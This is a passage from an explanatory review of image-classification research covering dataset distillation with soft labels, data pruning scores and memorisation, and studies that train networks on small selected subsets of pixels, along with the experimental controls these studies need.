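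These labels also take up storage, so counting only the images understates the size of the reduced dataset. For ImageNet-1k, 300 soft labels contain 300,000 numbers, about twice the number of pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image. *Hard Labels In!* (2025) notes that stored soft labels often take more memory than the images.

*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compares five large-scale methods with random photographs under all three kinds of label. The table gives results for four of the methods, with 50 images per class and a ResNet-18.

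| Training images | Hard labels | One soft label per image | Teacher relabels at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| Minimax Diffusion | 19.6% | 40.3% | 57.8% |
| D4M | 21.6% | 44.3% | 58.1% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |

With constant relabelling, no method beat randomly chosen photographs. These came within five percentage points of the full dataset, which gave 62.5% accuracy for the same amount of computation. Dey and colleagues found that accuracy in this setting depended mainly on the amount of computation. It hardly depended on which photographs they used, or on how many once there were about ten per class.

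With hard labels, only RDED beat random photographs. RDED cuts easily recognised patches out of real photographs and stitches several together into each image. Its lead shows that some parts of photographs are more useful for training than others, but it is not evidence that optimiser-generated images are useful.

Dey and colleagues conclude that image quality also matters little with fixed soft labels. This holds for different selections of real photographs, whose scores ranged from 7% to 38% with hard labels but only from 43% to 49% with soft ones. It holds less well for synthetic images, since SRe2L's still scored 21 points lower than random photographs.

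Distilled images do better on smaller pictures. Dey and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet with ten images per class. With hard labels, networks trained on images distilled by trajectory matching reached 20.1% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for networks trained on random photographs. With one teacher label per image, both reached 26.1%, so the teacher labels closed the gap.

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues gave random photographs soft labels and compared them with published trajectory-matching results. With ten images per class, training on the photographs gave 46.3% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the distilled images. This is some of the best evidence that optimised images can hold more information than the same number of photographs. A teacher's labels also cannot explain Yang and colleagues' findings about early training, because they trained on distilled images with fixed labels.

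Labels can carry extra information even without a teacher if the optimiser learns them along with the pixels, as in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*. A distilled set with learned labels therefore has an unfair advantage over photographs with hard labels. To correct for this, Dey and colleagues replaced the learned labels with a teacher's labels in the trajectory-matching method that had reached 85.5% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, with ten images per class, the method then beat random photographs by 2 points, compared with 12 when both had hard labels.

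### What the soft labels contain

Qin and colleagues also studied which information in the labels helps. On Tiny ImageNet with one photograph per class, the best teacher had barely trained. It had stopped at epoch 11, and its top guess for a photograph of a German shepherd was a bison, with a probability of 2%. With ten photographs per class, the best teacher had stopped at around epoch 50, by which time it recognised the dog. A student with little data seems to benefit most from what networks learn early, which fits the findings on distilled images.

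Qin and colleagues tested whether labels from a later teacher were merely too confident for the student to learn from. Making the probabilities more even improved accuracy but did not change which epoch was best. When they swapped the probability of one of the top few classes with that of the least likely class, accuracy fell considerably, so the student was benefiting from specific resemblances between classes and not only from softer targets.

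Another experiment removed every photograph of one class but kept that class's probabilities in the labels of the other photographs. The student still recognised the missing class almost as well as before. It could, for instance, have learned about German shepherds from the labels of other dogs, because the teacher that produced those labels had been trained on photographs of German shepherds.

They then kept the photographs of the class but set its probability to zero in the labels of all the other photographs. With one photograph per class, accuracy on that class fell to 0%. This part of the test may exaggerate the importance of labels. The early-stopped teacher often gives a photograph's correct class a low probability, so even the unchanged labels on the class's own photographs did little to train the student to predict it.

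Qin and colleagues kept random photographs unchanged and learned only their labels, by back-propagating through training. The learned labels were closest to those of a teacher stopped at epoch 13 for one photograph per class, and at epoch 25 for ten. They concluded that the optimiser had recovered an early-stopped teacher's labels without training a teacher. But the two sets of labels were not equivalent. With one photograph per class, training on the learned labels gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 7.6% for a single teacher's labels.

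### What comes from the starting images

Some of what distilled images contain, like the yellow cars described earlier, may be left over from the photographs the algorithm started from. Cazenavette and colleagues ran drifting both from random noise and from RDED's images, using features from several networks. These are their results with hard labels and 50 images per class.

| Network that supplied the features | Start from noise | Start from RDED's images |
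|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8.4% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.4% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| MoCo-v3 | 33.5% | 36.0% |

RDED's images gave 33.8% before any drifting. Drifting them with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, raised this by less than 3 points, to 36.5%, and drifting from noise with CLIP produced very poor training images. The 36.5% is therefore almost no evidence of what drifting with CLIP preserves. Drifting RDED's images with ResNet-18 features made them 12 points worse, while drifting them with DINOv3, which like MoCo-v3 learned without labels, improved them by 7 points. The runs from RDED's images also had half as many optimisation steps as those from noise, which probably left more of the starting images intact.

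### Training a different kind of network

Most distillation on small images uses a three-layer convolutional network, because larger ones take too much computation. Zhong and Liu (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets*, trained other networks on the resulting images. With ten images per class, distilled from CIFAR-10 by trajectory matching, the three-layer network reached 63.6% accuracy, ResNet-18 48.9% and ResNet-50 28.1%.

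Large networks also do worse than small ones when trained on a few real photographs, so distillation does not cause all of this drop. Zhong and Liu found that ResNet-50 was 35.5 points behind the three-layer network on distilled images and 4.9 points behind on the same number of random photographs. The gap narrows with larger distilled sets. It was 17 points at 50 images per class, and ResNet-50 was 3 points ahead with 500 images per class from a later version of trajectory matching.

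A small change in a network's design can affect how well it learns from distilled images. In *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 using a network with normalisation layers that rescale its internal values separately for each image. The same network reached 63.5% accuracy when trained on the distilled images. A version that differed only in rescaling across a whole batch reached 47.3%, although it was slightly better on the full dataset. Doubling the network's width made little difference, while adding a fourth layer lowered accuracy to 59.0%. Training new networks partly on the distilling network's features raised the 47.3% to 58.4%, but that gain is not evidence about the images because it depends on help from another network.

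Researchers cannot always avoid the problem by distilling with the network they want to train. When Dey and colleagues tried trajectory matching with a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, 10,000 optimisation steps barely changed the images' usefulness. The loss stayed near 0.999 for training sets of very different quality. In the trajectory-matching objective given earlier, a student whose weights never move has a loss of exactly 1, so these students ended almost as far from the expert's weights as they had started. The loss therefore gave the optimiser little information about how to improve the images.

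Newer methods can distil with larger networks, but they have not removed the dependence on network architecture. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation*, distilled CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and trained both ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 on the distilled images. With ten images per class, accuracy was 53.8% on ResNet-18 and 38.4% on ResNet-101. With 50 per class, it was 71.0% and 67.1%. Their comparison does not include random photographs, so it is unclear how much of the drop occurs because ResNet-101 needs more data of any kind.

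The same doubt applies to transformers. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that two of them lost over 40% accuracy on ImageNet-1k with ten images per class, and links this to their known weakness on small datasets. It also finds that changing only the batch size lowered accuracy by over 15% for two compact networks and by 3% to 4% for two large ResNets. A comparison that uses one training recipe for every network may partly measure how well the recipe suits each network.

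Soft labels complicate these tests further. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) uses a ResNet-18 to label the images for students of every architecture, and takes the high scores as evidence that the images do not depend on architecture. But random photographs can also produce high scores across architectures. When Qin and colleagues labelled 50 photographs per class with a ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 student reached 47.9% accuracy and a ResNet-50 reached 53.1%. The choice of networks can also affect scores more than the choice of images. In *HIERAMP* (2026), RDED's accuracy with ten images per class ranges from 28.7% to 42.3% across six teacher-student pairings.

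These results all concern networks trained from scratch. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports that distilled images usually transfer well between pre-trained networks when only a linear classifier is trained.

### Attempts to remove the dependence

Zhong and Liu used the same distilled images but changed how the larger network was trained. They randomly skipped some of its layers, which made it behave like a shallower network, and trained it partly to imitate the three-layer network. Together with a different optimiser and stronger random changes to the images during training, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.1% to 63.8%, level with the three-layer network. Without the imitation it reached 47.5%, so more than half of the gap closed without help from another network. The images contained information that ResNet-50 could use but ordinary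 training failed to extract, so poor transfer does not prove that the information is missing.

Other researchers try to make the images themselves less specific. Moser, Sarode and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, started from SRe2L, whose objective for an image $x$ with label $y$ has two terms:

$$\min_x\;\ell\big(f_\phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\,R_\theta(x)$$

Here $\phi$ are the weights of the network that must classify the images, and $\theta$ are the weights of the network whose internal statistics the images must match. SRe2L uses the same network for both terms, while PRISM uses networks of different designs and can average the second term over several of them.

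Moser and colleagues tested the images without a teacher's labels. They made about 1,200 per class, as many as in ImageNet-1k, starting from each real photograph once. A ResNet-18 reached 17.9% accuracy when trained on SRe2L's images, 39.1% on PRISM's and 70.0% on the real photographs. Most of PRISM's gain over SRe2L came from choosing a network at random for each image and keeping it throughout the optimisation, which gave 32.4% even with the same network for both terms of the loss. Using different networks for the two terms added 4 points, and using four networks for the second term added another 3. Variety among the networks therefore helped more than separating their roles. But even PRISM's images were much worse for training than the photographs they started from. Since the number of images was unchanged, the optimisation itself must have destroyed the missing information.

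With teacher labels, PRISM reached 49.4% accuracy at ten images per class, but much of this came from how the teachers labelled the images. In the tests that led to this result, two changes raised accuracy without altering the images. Changing the soft-label targets raised it from 21.2% to 29.5%, and later, reducing the batch size during relabelling from 1,024 to 50 raised it from 31.3% to 44.0%.

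Moser and colleagues trained only ResNets on PRISM's images. They left out vision transformers and ConvNeXt, arguing that images made with several convolutional networks already reflect a range of designs. This does not show that the images would work for a design outside that range. *DIVER* (2026) tests different designs more directly. It converts existing distilled sets into new ones to recover their class content, and reports marginal to substantial gains on other networks.

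Images distilled with one network can be useful for training a different one. Cazenavette and colleagues drifted images from noise using ResNet-18 features, and ResNet-18 students trained on ten of these images per class with hard labels reached 17.6% accuracy. When the features came from MoCo-v3, here a vision transformer, ResNet-18 students reached 27.0%.

### Controls needed before crediting the images

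A study that credits distilled images with preserving information needs at least these controls:

1. Train with hard labels. If the study also uses soft labels, give every set the same teacher, the same number of labels per image and the same amount of training.
2. Train on an equal number of random photographs with the same recipe. If distillation starts from chosen photographs or patches, test those as well, and repeat the distillation from noise.
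3. Train networks of several designs, with settings tuned for each, and measure how each does on random photographs.
4. Train from new random initial weights, not from a known initialisation.
5. State what data the distilling network had trained on. Even with hard labels and a start from noise, a pre-trained network can put into the pixels what it learned elsewhere.

Few results meet all of these conditions. Drifting with MoCo-v3 features works from noise, with hard labels and on a student of a different design, but Cazenavette and colleagues did not compare it with random photographs. Dey and colleagues' figures for photographs can't be used for this comparison, because the training recipes differ too much. With hard labels and ten images per class, SRe2L scored 8.1% in one study and 2.8% in the other. Trajectory matching on CIFAR-10 clearly beats random photographs on the small network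 it was designed around, but its images give 28.1% on ResNet-50, about the same as random photographs give on the small network.

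## What is lost when training examples are dropped?

Networks can often do without a large share of their training examples. Researchers have dropped half of CIFAR-10, and a fifth of ImageNet, with little or no loss of average accuracy. They mostly dropped typical images that resemble many others. When accuracy does fall, it can fall far more than the average on rare kinds of image and on classes the network already handles poorly.

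### Random subsampling

The simplest method keeps a random fraction $f$ of the examples. Common patterns then keep roughly their original frequency. If a class has 5,000 images and an experimenter keeps 10%, about 500 remain, give or take 40. Small groups are less safe. The chance that a group of $m$ examples disappears entirely is about

$$(1-f)^m$$

With $f=10\%$, a group of 50 images almost always leaves at least one behind, but a group of ten vanishes 35% of the time.

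Scored subsampling ranks the examples, usually by difficulty, and drops those at one end. Three scores have influenced most later work.

### Three scores

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network forgets each image. Let $a_i^{(k)}$ be 1 if the network classifies image $i$ correctly the $k$-th time the image comes up in a training batch, and 0 if not. The forgetting count is

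$$F_i=\sum_{k\ge 2}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{(k-1)}=1\ \text{and}\ a_i^{(k)}=0\big]$$

Images that the network never learns are treated as forgotten infinitely many times. Chen and colleagues later used the same kind of forgetting count to pick easy images for distillation.

On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs, compared with 91.7% on MNIST. The unforgettable images tended to show obvious examples of their class, such as a plane against a clear sky. Toneva and colleagues then dropped the least-forgotten images and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same when they dropped 30% of CIFAR-10 and fell by less than 0.2 points when they dropped 35%. Dropping images at random lowered accuracy much faster.

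Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that did not need a full training run. They trained ten networks for a few epochs and averaged the size of each example's error:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x)-y\|_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $y$ is the hard label. With two classes, the error is 0.14 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 1.27 when it gives that class 10%. As in gradient matching, an example with a small error barely changes the weights.

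Training on only the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 slightly improved test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues could drop a quarter of the images and lose about 1% accuracy or less. The original paper also reported that a related score, the size of each example's gradient, worked in untrained networks. In 2023 Kirsch traced that result to a software bug, and the corrected paper withdraws it.

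Both scores need labels. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, removed this requirement. They passed ImageNet images through a network that had learned without labels, and grouped the resulting feature vectors $\psi(x)$ into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that finds a set of centres $c_j$ close to the data. An image's difficulty is its distance from the nearest centre:

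$$\text{difficulty}(x)=\min_j\left(1-\frac{\psi(x)\cdot c_j}{\|\psi(x)\|\,\|c_j\|}\right)$$

Dropping the 20% of images closest to a centre left accuracy about the same. The easiest images of a black swan, for instance, were nearly interchangeable, while the hardest looked unusual.

### Where the scores stop working

A high score can mean that an image is informative or that its label is wrong. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images were forgotten the most. Paul and colleagues found something similar when they trained on different 40% slices of CIFAR-10, ranked by score. The best slice left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when 10% of the labels were random.

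The early results also carried over poorly to larger datasets and heavier pruning. When Sorscher and colleagues compared existing scores on ImageNet, only a few matched training on the full dataset while keeping 80% of the images. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such scores are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less. Paul and colleagues had already seen accuracy drop sharply under heavy pruning. They suspected that keeping only the hardest examples leaves out whole subpopulations that appear in the test data. Random subsampling rarely loses a large group, which makes it hard to beat when little data remains.

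### Redundant is not the same as absent

If dropping an example does not hurt performance, the example was redundant given the others. It may still have affected the full-data model, and the network trained without it may have learned the same information from the remaining examples.

The forgetting experiments make it fairly clear that a network can learn to recognise ordinary planes by training on unusual ones. Unforgettable images make up almost a third of CIFAR-10, yet removing them from the training set hardly changed the network's test accuracy. If the network had failed on even a tenth of the similar images in the test set, its accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points.

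Toneva and colleagues also trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable images and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching every 20 epochs. Accuracy on the unforgettable images fell only slightly while the network trained on the forgettable ones, and the drop was much larger in the opposite case. So training on the harder images did more to preserve accuracy on the easier ones than the reverse.

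Redundancy also depends on what the network learned beforehand. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. A well-chosen 10% of the CIFAR-10 images worked as well as all of them. A ResNet starting from random weights would have performed worse without many of the remaining images.

The dropped images can also affect which images are kept. Toneva and colleagues needed the whole dataset to decide which images to drop, and Xu and colleagues used a model trained on the full dataset to find their two easy images per class.

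### Rare examples that networks memorise

Some examples have no substitute in the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this with a leave-one-out comparison that tests networks on the left-out example itself:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in S\big]-\Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin S\big]$$

where $h$ is a network trained on the set $S$. If networks that trained on an image label it correctly 98% of the time, and networks that did not do so 20% of the time, its memorisation value is 0.78. A value near zero means the other images were enough to learn the label.

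Retraining a network without each example in turn would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set for about 1,400 networks and left out for the other 600, so they could use the same networks to estimate the effect of leaving out any image. For CIFAR-100, they trained 4,000 networks.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random images were removed. The gap may be small partly because a random third of the dataset includes about a third of the memorised images, and partly because the memorised group contains mislabelled pictures, whose removal should do no harm and may help.

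A second experiment shows more clearly which test images are affected. Feldman and Zhang took every pair of a training image and a test image from the same class, and estimated how much training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly. They kept the pairs where this influence was at least 0.15 and the training image was clearly memorised. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had that much influence.

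They then removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained.

| CIFAR-100 test images | All training images | Influential ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 test images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 percentage points of accuracy lost overall. Feldman and Zhang had selected them because they were sensitive to the removal of particular training images, so a large drop on them was expected. Accuracy on the other test images barely changed, which is the useful result. Each memorised training image mainly helped with one or two test images that looked like it.

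Some of these pairs result from how the dataset was collected. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources. The effect would probably be smaller in real data with fewer duplicates.

Retraining only a linear classifier on features learned from the full dataset hides almost all of this memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, then repeated the procedure with every layer but the last frozen. Only 38 images had memorisation values above 0.25, against 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen features already placed the unusual images near others of their class, so the last layer had almost nothing left to memorise. If someone tested the effect of dropping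 examples only with frozen features, they would conclude that almost none of the examples mattered.

It is unclear how closely memorisation matches the difficulty scores that take less compute. Sorscher and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.7 between memorisation and the error norm, one such score, on ImageNet, but Paul and colleagues found no correlation on CIFAR-100.

### Classes that lose most of their images

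Scores rank images across the whole dataset, so most of the dropped images can come from a few classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several scores by worst-class as well as average accuracy. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training, and the images with the largest fluctuations are kept. It had arguably the best average accuracy with VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. But when only 10% of CIFAR-100 was kept, this score left some classes with no images.

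Pruning by this score removed the most images from the classes where the full-data model was weakest. A likely reason is that the probability also stays steady, and low, for images that a network never learns. Average accuracy held up because the easier classes kept their images. Sorscher and colleagues had noticed that every score they tried on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, so they partly rebalanced them. The rebalancing may be why their preliminary check found no substantial differences between classes.

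Methods based on forgetting counts and error norms instead prune the easier classes more heavily, but they barely improved performance on the worst class. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with a small example in which each data point is a single number. Class 0 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, class 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is a threshold between them. With equal numbers of each class, the threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of class 0 and 12.1% of class 1.

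Dropping the images closest to their class mean removes more of class 0, because that class is more tightly packed. But the best threshold hardly moves, because all the images near it remain. Dropping images of class 0 at random removes some from every part of the class, including near the threshold, which then shifts in favour of class 1. The two error rates become equal, at 9.1%, when class 1 has twice as many images as class 0, the same ratio as their standard deviations. This raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

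Their method, DRoP, follows from this. It trains a network on the full dataset, measures its accuracy $r_k$ on held-out images of each class $k$, and keeps a share of the class proportional to its error rate:

$$s_k=\frac{s\,(1-r_k)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep, $N_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, and $N$ is the total number of images. Suppose two classes of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and the experimenter wants to keep half the data. DRoP then keeps 25% of the first class and 75% of the second. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and spreads the excess over the other classes. Within each class, it chooses images at random.

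Dropping half of CIFAR-100 according to per-class quotas raised VGG-19's worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6%. Training on the full dataset with more weight on the weak classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Quotas also helped when the groups were combinations of a bird and its background instead of classes.

Random choice within the classes mattered, as did the class sizes. When Vysogorets and colleagues kept the class sizes that an existing score had produced but chose the images within each class at random, the worst class often did better than with the images the score had picked.

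### Hard examples or easy ones?

Toneva and colleagues could drop the easiest 30% of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, while Chen and colleagues could leave out the hardest 63.5% when distilling it to ten images per class. Sorscher and colleagues offer a theory that allows for both results, in which it is better to keep hard examples when data is abundant and easy ones when it is scarce. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and hard ones fix its exact position, which helps little until the network has learned the rough one. Sorscher and colleagues derived this for a linear classifier and saw the same switch in a ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10.

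*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) derives the best choice exactly for a similar classifier trained with squared error. Each of the $n$ examples is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and a flat boundary determines the labels without error. The ratio $\phi=d/n$ is large when data is scarce. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary. An experimenter who knows the boundary keeps a share $p$ of the examples, and the margins of the kept examples have mean $\mu_1$, mean square $\mu_2$ and variance $\nu$.

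With far fewer examples than dimensions, the trained weights are roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Every example contributes its margin in the right direction and random noise in all the others, so the test error is about

$$E\approx\frac12-\frac{\sqrt{p}\,\mu_1}{\pi\sqrt{\phi}}$$

Keeping only large margins raises $\mu_1$ but lowers $p$. The best compromise keeps the easiest 54%.

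With abundant data the error is

$$E=\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{K},\qquad K=\frac{\phi}{p-\phi}\cdot\frac{\mu_2\,\nu}{\mu_1^2}$$

Squared error is zero only when the classifier scores every example at exactly +1 or −1, whatever its margin. A linear classifier can't do this when the margins differ, and the misfit acts as noise, so it is best to keep examples with nearly equal margins. Normally distributed data is densest at the boundary, so a band there can be very thin and still hold enough examples. The best choice is about $2d$ examples, in a thin band on each side of the boundary, close to it but not touching.

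The formulas give these test errors:

| Examples kept | Scarce data ($d=10n$) | Abundant data ($n=100d$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 2.4% |
| Easiest 54% | 41% | 2.4% |
| Hardest 50% | 48% | 1.0% |
| Hardest 2% | 50% | 0.27% |

Choosing well makes a large difference with abundant data and almost none with scarce data, where the main danger is keeping the hard examples.

When data is abundant, part of the gain from pruning comes from training with squared-error loss. Dohmatob's classifier, which uses this loss, has an error that falls only as $1/\sqrt n$ on the full dataset but as $1/n$ with pruning. Sorscher and colleagues' classifier is trained differently, and its error already falls as $1/n$ without pruning.

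In this theory, the experimenter also knows the boundary the network is supposed to learn, so the choice of examples carries information about that boundary. In practice, imperfect networks score the examples. Sorscher and colleagues calculated that if the scoring network's boundary is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

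Which examples to keep also depends on the quality of the labels. According to *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025), keeping hard examples beats using everything only if data is abundant and the labels are good. If the labels come from an unreliable source but the scorer is excellent, keeping easy examples is better. The paper uses this to interpret results on language models, where training on 1,000 curated problems gave a better average score on a mathematics competition than training on the 59,000 they came from. On the hardest questions, however, larger training sets generally did better.

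Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, analyse a case closer to real classes, a Gaussian mixture in which each class is a round cloud of points and the two clouds overlap. In their example, each centre lies 0.8 standard deviations from the midpoint between them. A point at the midpoint is equally likely to belong to either class. For a point two standard deviations from the midpoint in the direction of one centre, the odds are about 25 to 1 that it belongs to that centre's class. Hard examples, which lie near the midpoint, are therefore mostly noise here, while easy ones show where the centres are.

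Cui and Lu trained a classifier on all the data, used it to drop the points near its own decision boundary, and trained a second classifier on the rest. The second could be more accurate than the first, even though the method used no outside knowledge of the answer. When they flipped 20% of the labels, dropping the points that the first classifier got wrong also helped. However, they kept the penalty on large weights fixed throughout, and tuning it might give the same improvement without dropping any points.

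They also found a problem with the advice to keep easy examples when data is scarce. In a related task with correct labels, the labels used to train the scorer counted toward the same small limit as the rest. Keeping the examples far from the scorer's boundary was then consistently worse than keeping those near it, although it was better when the scorer used the true boundary. A scorer points in the wrong direction when it is trained on very little data, and the examples far from its boundary push the final classifier the same way.

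## How much of each image can be removed?

A single image also contains a lot of redundancy, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Researchers have blanked out 95% of every CIFAR-10 image, or 90% of every ImageNet image, and still trained networks that lost little accuracy. These results depend heavily on which pixels are kept. If a model trained on the full dataset selects them, the selection itself can reveal the image's class to the new network.

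### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a method for finding a small set of pixels that is enough for a trained network's decision. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the network gives its predicted class for image $x$. For a set of pixels $S$, let $x_S$ be the same image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by an average value. The set is a sufficient input subset if

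$$f(x_S)\ge\tau$$

and no smaller set within it also reaches the threshold $\tau$, which might be 99%. There are far too many possible sets to test them all, so the algorithm works backwards:

1. Start with the full image.
2. Try blanking each remaining pixel in turn, and blank the one whose loss leaves $f$ highest.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank, recording the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one blanked, until $f$ reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels are the subset.
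5. Blank that subset in the original image and search the rest for another, stopping when what is left no longer reaches $\tau$.

Step 3 continues even after $f$ drops below $\tau$, because $f$ can rise again as the algorithm removes more pixels. The algorithm may not find the smallest possible subset, but removing any single pixel from the subset it finds brings $f$ below $\tau$.

The number of subsets depends on how the network combines evidence. The algorithm finds two subsets if either the wheels or the windscreen is enough for the network to recognise a car, and one subset containing both if the network needs them together.

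The search takes about half a million evaluations of the network for a CIFAR-10 image and about 4 billion for an ImageNet image. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a faster version for ImageNet that blanks 100 pixels at a time and uses the gradient to choose them.

### Training on 5% of the pixels

On CIFAR-10, three standard convolutional networks needed an average of 2% to 3% of an image's pixels, or about 25, to classify it with 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then ran backward selection on every training and test image, kept the last 5% of the pixels (51 out of 1,024) and set the rest to zero. They trained new networks on the reduced training images and tested them on the reduced test images. For ImageNet, they kept 10% of the pixels.

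| Images used for training and testing | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Inception v3 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 95.17% | 77.21% |
| Selected pixels (5% or 10%) | 94.96% | 71.37% |
| The same number of random pixels | 51.27% | 64.53% |

Four volunteers classified 100 of the reduced CIFAR-10 images with 19.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% when they saw 30% of the pixels and 68.2% when they saw half. Carter and colleagues concluded that the datasets contain patterns that predict the class but are meaningless to people, and that networks "overinterpret" them. However, the volunteers saw no training examples, while the networks had trained on 50,000 images reduced in the same way.

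The new networks also learned something specific to the reduced images. Carter and colleagues found that the ResNet-18 trained on selected pixels was only 21% accurate on ordinary full images.

On ImageNet, the pixels that made a network confident often lay outside the object. For a pizza they showed mainly the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they showed sky. Many were near the edges of the image, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. But the positions also depend on the search algorithm. The faster algorithm favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 too, but the slower one mostly did not. With one network it did pick many pixels along the bottom edge, largely because it broke ties in a fixed order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre.

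### Can the choice of pixels carry the label?

Selecting which 5% of an image's pixels to keep requires running a trained network on the whole image. The pixels kept are the ones that best support that network's prediction, so they may pass the prediction on to the next network.

Carter and colleagues found that networks of one design could learn from pixels chosen by a network of another. They concluded that the pixels contain valid signals that do not depend on the choosing network, but the detailed results fit the other explanation at least as well.

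| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet-20 | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG-16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy of a network trained on the reduced images depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on its own design. ResNet-20 reaches 92.5% when trained on full images, but 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet-18 selected. The remaining pixels could encode ResNet-18's predictions, since removing 95% of each image should not make a weaker network better at recognising what the image shows. Comparing individual mistakes would test this, because a network that had learned to use those encoded predictions should misclassify the same images as ResNet-18.

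Networks already trained on full images performed poorly on pixels selected by another network. One ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different initial weights, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues inferred that many different patterns can predict the class and that each network relies on its own. The result is also consistent with the choice of pixels encoding the class through patterns that a new network can learn from 50,000 examples but that were absent from an existing network's training.

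The pixels' colours alone could carry such a code. If every image were an equal mix of red and blue pixels scattered at random, someone who knew each image's class could keep only the red pixels for cats and only the blue ones for dogs. A new network would then classify the reduced images perfectly, although the full images contained no information about the class.

Carter and colleagues avoided the worst form of this problem by selecting pixels based on the class the network predicted, not the true class. The selected pixels therefore cannot hold more information about the true class than the full image did. But the selection can concentrate information from the whole image into 51 pixels, so "5% of the pixels" understates what the new network receives. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if a method for explaining predictions uses the predicted class to select parts of the input, those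 parts can make that class look more likely than it is and can leave out evidence for other classes.

The ImageNet results suggest that pixel selection keeps evidence for a single class and discards evidence for the alternatives. Selected pixels give higher top-1 accuracy than random pixels (71.4% versus 64.5%) but lower top-5 accuracy (83.7% versus 85.4%), which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

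Pixels chosen at random avoid the problem because the choice does not depend on the image. This makes the accuracies of 51% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet much more reliable evidence of how much information a small fraction of the pixels contains. The ImageNet result is less surprising than it sounds because the images in this comparison measured 299 by 299 pixels. Ten per cent of that is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a complete 95 by 95 image.

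### Information in the shape of the mask

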